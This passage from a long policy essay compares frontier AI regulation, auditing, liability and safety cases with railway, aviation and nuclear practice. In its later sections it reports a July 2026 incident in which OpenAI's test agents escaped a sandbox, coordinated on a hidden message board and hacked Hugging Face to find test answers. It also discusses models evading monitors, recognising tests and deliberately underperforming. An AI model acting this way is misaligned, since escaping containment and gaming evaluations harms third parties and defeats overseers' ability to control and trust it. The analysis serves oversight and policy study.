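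The phrase keeps the code from going out of date, since the duty changes as research advances. But the newest method is often the least tested, and two competent evaluators may disagree about which methods are at the forefront. The definition could also lead to the ratchet that Fingleton described in nuclear power. If one developer runs a volunteer study with 500 people, the AI Office could come to expect 500 from every developer, even if 200 would have been enough to answer the question.

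### Comparing a new model with an old one

The code contains a version of the railways' reference system. If a developer can show that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" for a given risk, it can skip some duties for that risk, including evaluation by outsiders.

| | Reference system on European railways | Safe reference model in the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for trusting the old system | Use has already proved its safety acceptable | It was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, or its developer completed the code's risk process and reported to the AI Office |
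| Current acceptability | It would still qualify for approval | The developer has no reasonable grounds to think the risk unacceptable |
| Similarity | Similar functions, interfaces and conditions of use | No materially different risk scenario, benchmark scores that are no higher apart from minor differences, and no known difference that would materially raise the risk |
| Who checks | An independent assessment body | The developer, subject to later questions from the AI Office |

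The first row is the weak one because a model can qualify by having been on sale by a certain date, even if nobody has established from its use that it was safe. The French signalling system that misled the engineers on the Cambrian Coast line had no service record either, but in that case an independent assessor queried it.

The benchmark condition limits the harm from this ground because developers cannot use it for a new model that clearly outscores all earlier ones. The comparison therefore mainly helps developers of smaller or cheaper models. The developer of a frontier model has neither a reference system nor a code with a pass level, so it has to use the railways' third ground, an explicit estimate of the risk, which is the hardest of the three to do well.

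Such a model also needs outside evaluators with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. This is stricter than the railway rule, which allows an assessor from another department of the same company. A developer may go ahead without outside evaluators if it looks early for qualified ones, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and fails to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

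### What a signature is worth

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Neither Meta nor any leading Chinese developer is on the list. Meta had announced in advance that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

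The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The Commission says its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the code. A company that has not signed must show compliance by other adequate means and has more to explain, as does an applicant who departs from the common route for certifying small airplanes.

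The benefit is smaller than a harmonized standard would bring because, according to the code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The endorsement was also less thorough than the FAA's, since the Commission endorsed the code as a whole, while the FAA accepted the ASTM standards with many changes.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

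These powers let the AI Office reject a developer's reasoning, but only by intervening. A developer must send the office its report before release but need not wait for a reply. This is closer to OSHA's arrangement than the FAA's, although the AI Office, unlike OSHA, receives the developer's argument at the start.

The AI Office's ability to test those arguments is less certain. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, dates the first formal requests to 24 August and says developers of the most capable models received additional questions about their systemic-risk duties. The procedural rules for fines were still in draft in October (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining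 clock*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents and how they had changed their risk assessments in response.

That month several campaign groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, told EU leaders in a letter that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The letter, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. The complaint is fair. An inspector can check a vessel's wall with a gauge, but the AI Office could check the volunteer study only by examining the raw data or repeating the experiment.

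The European Commission has also begun to publish advice on interpreting the code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to divide responsibility within a company for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and contains a detailed checklist. Such advice may settle small questions quickly, but British nuclear designers came to treat ONR's guidance as a list of requirements, and AI developers might treat the Commission's advice the same way.

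### California and New York: publish and comply

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, and incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

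Both developers in the example could comply with SB 53. One would publish a threshold of "double" and the other "triple", though each would then have to keep to it. For a violation, such as breaking the framework or making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's revenue. No official approves the framework or can order a developer to replace a weak threshold.

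A chemical company's internal standards must still meet OSHA's test of good practice, but SB 53 sets no such minimum for AI developers. It requires a developer to explain how it takes account of outside standards, but the main ones don't set a pass level that the developer could adopt. Publishing the thresholds still has some value, because researchers and rival companies can compare them and embarrass a developer whose threshold is unusually lax.

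New York's RAISE Act nearly gave officials a ground for refusal. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. State lawyers and courts, rather than developers, would have decided what risk was unreasonable, though developers would have found their decisions hard to predict. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill in December 2025, and the amended law drops the prohibition and largely follows California's approach. It is due to take effect in January 2027, with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee it.

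### Bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals from members of Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which is the closest equivalent to aircraft certification. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

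A regulator with the power to refuse still needs a basis for deciding when to refuse. Under the MONITOR Act, an official who read in the volunteer study that success had risen from 10 to 25 percent would have to decide whether that was too much. The FAA had full authority over the 787's batteries and still accepted an inadequate nail test.

### The White House accord: auditors before standards

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and behavior, an internal team that checks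 those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies set in early December. By 31 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and they aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

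The auditors will therefore be in place up to a month before the standards they are supposed to audit against, which each company will write for itself. An auditor could confirm that a developer applied its "triple" rule correctly but would have no agreed basis for saying that the rule is too loose. The companies have also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If they do, they will resemble a standards committee made up entirely of manufacturers, which ANSI's balance rule exists to prevent.

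The accord also has no equivalent of the railways' accreditation of assessors, which keeps a company from hiring whoever is cheapest and most agreeable. Two people who sell audits have pointed to this gap, though both have a commercial interest in rules that favor established firms. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who would undercut them.

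Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues had already proposed a fuller system, with four levels of assurance, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). At the first level, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors use more confidential information and examine the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

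Their proposal also addresses auditors' incentives. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They would also state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stopped being true. Automatic lapsing suits AI well because, as Brundage and colleagues note, a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its system.

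Several contributors work for organizations that assess AI models, so they have an obvious interest in more auditing. The larger difficulty is that, by their own definition, much of an audit consists of comparing a company's practices with relevant standards. They want auditors to define criteria themselves, not just check the company's, which would help. But private auditors would then write the first warrants for AI one contract at a time, and each might choose a different multiple for the volunteer study.

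### Negligence and the tugboats without radios

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in the United States, without any new law, because courts judge whether a developer was negligent by what reasonable practice required. A document such as NIST's framework could help a court decide what reasonable practice was, even though developers did not have to follow it.

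Their main example is a 1932 case in which two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. A weather broadcast would have warned them, but neither had a working radio receiver. Few tugs did, though receivers were cheap compared with the cargo. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

Hand later turned this reasoning into a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the size of the loss L. Suppose an extra round of testing would cost $20 million and reduce the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in 1,000. The expected benefit is

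1/1,000 × $10 billion = $10 million,

so a developer could skip the tests without being negligent. A British employer facing the same figures, with a disproportion factor of ten, would have to spend up to $100 million. The arithmetic is easy, but no one has a sound way to estimate the one in 1,000.

The tugboat case shows that common practice in an industry does not excuse weak precautions, so a developer could lose even if every rival ran equally weak tests. But the case does not show that voluntary standards are binding. American courts generally treat such standards as evidence that a jury may weigh, whereas in Britain, by statute, an approved code changes what each side has to prove. The content of the AI standards also limits their use as evidence. A plaintiff could use NIST's framework against a developer that never measured biological risk, but not to show that "triple" was the wrong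 limit.

A published framework might be more useful to a plaintiff, because a court can compare what the developer promised with what it did. A cautious company lawyer would foresee this and advise promising less. Causation is also a problem when a criminal uses the model. Kierans and colleagues point to the nuclear industry, where operators with inadequate security remain liable for harm by third parties, and suggest the same principle for AI.

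They also propose a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the liability of American nuclear operators. A federal body would certify AI developers' risk practices and cap the liability of those it certified. It could accept or refuse a developer's methods, and the cap would give developers a reason to apply. But the cap would not reduce the danger, and the certifier would have to know which practices justified it. The European Commission abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025, but new EU product liability rules that cover software apply from 9 December 2026.

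Negligence law works slowly and after the harm has happened. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, the UK Supreme Court decided in 2011 what employers should have known about noise in the 1980s, a delay that would put a ruling on an AI model released in 2026 at around 2050.

### When to write the standard

The case for waiting is that nobody knows how a volunteer's success in planning a laboratory procedure relates to the chance of an attack. If a committee wrote "no more than double" into a standard next year, people would trust the number more than the evidence justified, as happened with the four-second rule for pilots. A weak standard can also protect the companies that follow it, as the 90-decibel code protected the knitting companies from Stephanie Baker's claim. And companies may stop thinking once they have a list to complete. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that, before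 Fukushima, Japan's nuclear industry followed formal compliance procedures while engaging in "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

ASME's committee could draw on thousands of boiler explosions when it began work in 1911. AI committees lack comparable experience, so they have reason to be modest, but that is not a good reason to wait for it, given how severe the failures might be.

Waiting for a standard leaves developers releasing models on thresholds they chose themselves, and competition favors whoever chose the loosest. The developer with the "triple" rule reaches the market while its cautious rival is still adding safeguards. The reasoning also stays scattered among private reports and contracts, where few outsiders can find its mistakes. Even a poor published standard gives critics a single text to attack, as Lewis's group attacked the *Reactor Safety Study*.

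The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A committee could settle now how to conduct a volunteer study: how many people to recruit, how long to give them, how to elicit the model's best performance, and which raw data to hand over. Mistakes there would be fairly easy to correct, and comparable results would help everyone learn how to interpret them. Setting the wrong pass level could do lasting damage. A pass level could still be useful if it were provisional, published with its assumptions, and set to expire within months. ANSI's rules allow five years between reviews, which is far too long for a test of models that developers replace several times a year.

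## Frontier AI: incidents, operating experience and safety arguments

If a committee did set a provisional pass level for AI models, someone would have to correct it as evidence came in. In older industries, much of the evidence for such corrections came from accidents and close calls. AI developers had a serious incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. They ran in a sandbox, a computing environment that should have no way out to the internet. The agents got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

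About 1,200 agents found a secret message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test.

### Which incidents developers must report

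California officials decided that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. That law requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
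- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), says that reporting would help the government monitor and respond to dangerous new capabilities. But the first three triggers require actual harm, and the agents injured nobody. It is debatable whether the fourth applies, because OpenAI had told the agents to hack but had not authorized the message board. The legal research institute LawAI considered whether the attack was reportable under California, New York or Illinois law, and called the answer "far from clear".

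| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The four kinds of incident above | "Critical safety incidents", as New York defines them | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
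| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Publication | An anonymized annual summary from January 2027 | Annual reports by the office | No duty to publish |

Of the three, the EU code is the most likely to cover an attack like this one, because a serious cybersecurity breach is enough by itself to require a report. The developer must then follow its first report with a root cause analysis. But the Commission could not enforce developers' duties until 2 August, and lawyers could dispute how far those duties apply to a model in internal testing.

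Reporting requirements that apply only after harm has occurred exclude near misses, which proved the most useful events in aviation. Six weeks before TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain, another crew narrowly missed the same mountain. Nobody was injured, so a trigger based on harm would not have covered the event. A lower threshold would bring in many trivial reports, however, and the state would need analysts who could recognize the important ones.

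Outsiders can't tell what developers have filed in California so far, because the reporting section of the law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts the reports from public-records requests. Under that section, the Office of Emergency Services must review the reports and may pass them on to the legislature or the federal government, but the section gives it no power to investigate or to order a correction. Developers and members of the public can submit reports through the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Large developers also use the portal to send summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

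Most of what outsiders know comes from companies that disclosed it voluntarily and could decide what to leave out. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI itself revealed the attack, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. OpenAI then asked California for a stricter law.

### Public databases and invited investigators

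Public databases of AI incidents mostly collect news reports. The AI Incident Database entry on the Hugging Face attack is a list of articles from The Guardian, Reuters, Wired and others. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor whose summaries are AI-generated and do not represent its official views. Its 21 July entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), names only Hugging Face as a victim. A week later, Reuters reported that the agents had also compromised a customer of another company, Modal Labs. Such databases help researchers find cases, but they seldom contain anything that journalists have not already learned. NASA's aviation database is more informative because pilots describe their own mistakes in it.

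OpenAI did let outsiders investigate. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at the company. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where marked.

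METR later called for deeper investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run the models themselves and reproduce the behavior, read full transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier incidents of the same kind. They might also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behavior disappears.

The NTSB has a legal right to the evidence it needs after a crash, whereas METR had access only by invitation. No American regulator can issue the equivalent of an airworthiness directive for an AI model. The EU's AI Office can demand information and restrict a model, but it would be investigating developers whose risk reports it had already received. American aviation avoids this conflict by separating the NTSB from the FAA.

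### What a billion users can show

More than a billion people use AI systems, which should produce an enormous operating record. Suppose they hold 500 billion conversations in a year and none leads to a catastrophe. By the 3/n rule, this supports an upper limit of

3 / 500 billion = 6 × 10⁻¹² catastrophes per conversation.

The limit per conversation is small, but at that rate another 500 billion conversations over the next year would produce three catastrophes. Doubling the number of users would halve the limit per conversation but leave the limit per year at three, because there would be twice as many conversations.

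The record is much better evidence about common harms. If a model gave dangerous medical advice once in a million conversations, it would do so 500,000 times a year. A developer that checked a random sample of one in every thousand conversations would find about 500 cases, enough to measure the rate and to see whether a change had reduced it.

Even these calculations assume that people used the same system all year. METR published its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and of its successor, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, twelve weeks later. Twelve weeks without a catastrophe would support an upper limit of about 13 a year. Years of harmless conversations with weaker models may also be poor evidence of what a model with a new ability will do. Less than a month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, had crossed the company's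 critical threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously. Fortune (2026) reports that the company said it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security.

Misuse also changes in response to defenses, unlike physical failures such as corrosion. People who want to misuse a model look for ways around its safeguards and share them. A failure rate that a developer measures may therefore be wrong a few months later.

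A period without known incidents may not show that a safeguard works, either. In August Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, that it had failed to notice for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap led Anthropic to revise its past assessment of chemical and biological risk. If nobody exploited the gap, that is evidence about how many people were trying, not about how well the classifiers would have stopped them.

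Unlike steel, a model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently from how it behaves in use. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar, detecting emissions tests and reducing pollution only while they lasted. Operating experience can help because it comes from real use, but only if the developer notices the bad behavior when it happens.

Some experience does carry over from one model to the next. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage the company's work, and set out conditions under which the analysis would apply to later models with similar capabilities and risks. Opus 4.1 met these conditions, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which followed within a few months, did not. Anthropic deliberately left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's public use, because a later model would have no such record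 before its release.

This is a sensible way to handle small changes, and it resembles the railways' use of a reference system. The difficulty is deciding when a change is no longer small. Even for jet engines, the FAA admitted that the industry had never agreed on how to tell a new engine from a derivative.

### The warrants in one risk report

Anthropic now publishes risk reports that cover several models at once. The 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July. It focuses on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" in its previous report to "low".

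The argument consists of numbered claims and subclaims. Written as general rules, four of the warrants behind them are roughly these:

| Warrant | Backing | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| If monitoring finds no serious misbehavior, there is probably none | Evidence that the models lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade oversight on purpose | Anthropic concedes that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes |
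| If earlier models with similar training were not severely misaligned, a new one probably is not | Experience with those models | Capabilities and behavior might change suddenly as models grow |
| If severe misalignment is easy to notice when researchers deliberately train it into a model, it would also be easy to notice when it arose by accident | Experiments in which researchers did this | Anthropic became less confident after the Hugging Face attack |
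| If a model behaves well in an alignment assessment, it will behave well in use | Checks on whether the assessment still works when a model might recognize a test | Models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes |

Most of the other warrants depend on the first. Anthropic's only evidence that earlier models were not severely misaligned is that it looked for signs and found none, which means little if those models could hide the signs. The four warrants together therefore give less assurance than four independent arguments would, just as two backup generators running on the same contaminated fuel give little more protection than one.

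Anthropic also argues that it would probably catch a misaligned model before the model did catastrophic harm inside the company. The model would probably try several times, many of the attempts would happen where monitoring operates, and the monitors would catch at least one. Suppose they catch 30 percent of attempts. The chance that they miss ten in a row is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03,

so they would catch at least one with a probability of about 97 percent. But this assumes that the attempts are independent. If a model acts through a channel that nobody monitors, the monitors will miss all ten for the same reason. The OpenAI agents' message board shows that this is a practical concern, although it concerned another company's models and monitoring. Anthropic treats irreversible harms separately, such as a model copying itself out of the company, because there might be no second chance to catch those.

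### When models stop failing the tests

The best-known warrant in AI safety arguments is that a model lacks an ability if it fails tests of that ability even after evaluators have tried hard to bring it out with strong prompting and suitable tools. Its backing is the difficulty of the tests and the effort of the evaluators. Two obvious rebuttals are that the evaluators may have missed a technique that someone else will find, and that the model may have underperformed deliberately.

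Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 used the same kind of reasoning. It claimed that the model could not undermine the company's alignment assessment, partly because the model was not reliable enough on complex tasks, a kind of argument that gets weaker as models improve.

In practice, the warrant has failed mainly because models now pass the tests. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not find an upper limit on what the model could do. METR concluded from other evidence, including information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The warrant may still be true, but a developer cannot use it without a test that the model fails.

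The same problem had already affected Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). Its tests of whether models could automate AI research had become too easy, so the claim that the models could not do this rested largely on a survey of 16 employees. By the 3/n rule, even if 16 randomly chosen people all agreed, almost one in five of their colleagues might still disagree. In a May review, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticized the survey's sample size and wording, and noted that AI could speed up research substantially long before it replaced researchers. METR's updated review shows that it nevertheless accepted the conclusion, so it was distinguishing between whether a claim is probably true and whether its author has supported it well.

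### Do AI safety cases come too late?

Specialists in older safety-critical systems have a broader complaint. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that the founding papers on AI safety cases justify the method by its use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Engineers in those industries begin the safety case during design and revise it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly argued that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no dangerous ability. Unless they adopt the older method, its success elsewhere gives them no reason to expect the same results.

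The three York researchers compare this with aircraft. An airplane is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm. Test flights without a crash would not be enough to show that it is safe, and a bird-strike test of the engine is only one step in the argument. For AI, such decisions might include keeping information about weapons out of the training data, or declining to build a model whose written reasoning is harder to follow.

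One paper sketches how a developer might record its reasoning about weapons. In this example, the developer cannot remove every relevant fact from the training data, so it uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that method is imperfect, the developer also teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The argument covers development, release and later monitoring, and an outsider can see what the developer did at each stage.

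The criticism is fair for much of the early work. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, who wrote one of the founding papers in 2024, explicitly concentrated on deployment decisions, though they said their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. Marie Buhl and colleagues briefly discussed a system's whole life, and a later paper by Benjamin Hilton and colleagues considered steps during development, including a separate safety case for the first stage of training. Feakins and colleagues find these discussions too brief, and object that separate cases would hide how decisions at one stage affect the next.

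Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has a different objection to safety cases. He thinks that writing them makes developers reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The York group answers that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence throughout development, and that writing one merely to approve a decision is a known misuse of the method. The Nimrod case was written that way despite decades of experience with safety cases, so Greenblatt's worry is still reasonable.

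The report Anthropic published in mid-August partly answers the complaint. It has sections on whether the particular training processes could have produced misalignment, on containing models during training, and on reviewing models before the company uses them internally. But it appeared more than two months after METR tested Mythos 5, so for that model the argument came after the fact.

A harder problem for the York proposal is that AI developers lack the rules that make design decisions count as evidence. An engine designer can calculate how thickening a blade affects its strength, but an AI developer has to train and test a model to learn how a change in training data affects whether the model will deceive people. A record of careful decisions would help reviewers find hazards the developer had overlooked, but each decision would still need a warrant linking it to safer behavior. The York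 group acknowledges that other industries derive safety requirements from established regulations and standards that frontier AI lacks.

### METR as a reviewer

In older industries, someone other than the claimant usually reviews an important safety argument. METR has come closest to that role for AI, on terms that varied a good deal within a few months. METR (2026) describes its access for the September review of Mythos 5.1. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

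| METR's work in 2026 | What it could examine | What the developer could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI incident, August | Evidence at OpenAI's offices, for six days | Redact it |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and the model for ten working days | Edit it, though METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment argument, October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Redact it or veto publication |
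| AI research at Anthropic, November | Internal data and staff, over eleven weeks | Redact non-public information |

Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during the company's checks. A reviewer who knows that the company under review can veto publication may still write more cautiously, and readers cannot tell whether that happened.

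The November work concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because models could become more capable faster than people develop safeguards for them. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold at roughly twice the pace of progress before AI assistance. In August it told the public that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

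METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. No available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2. The dispute was about how a developer should describe an uncertain result close to its own limit, and Anthropic's public wording made the result sound clearer than it was.

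METR published its own estimate the same day, 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes it. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held some fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

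Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether they mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgment as well as its honesty.

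Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger that METR was assessing. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial advantage, and outsiders cannot tell how much was redacted for each reason. INPO has a better-tested reason for keeping its evaluations of nuclear plants confidential, but the public has the same difficulty judging them.

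The access was still valuable. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Greenblatt, a well-informed outsider, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation, wishes it had redacted less, and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the full evidence.

Academic peer review differs from METR's reviews in who controls it. A journal's editor chooses the referees, who can recommend against publication, and readers can usually examine the evidence in the published paper. Anthropic decided whether to give METR access, and METR's finding in May that a report was inadequate did not oblige the company to withdraw a model. However, METR spent eleven weeks interviewing the people whose work it was reviewing, which few journal referees do. METR's comments can also lead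 to a second draft, as referees' comments do at a journal. METR reviewed the February version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and then a March revision, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revision (METR, 2026).
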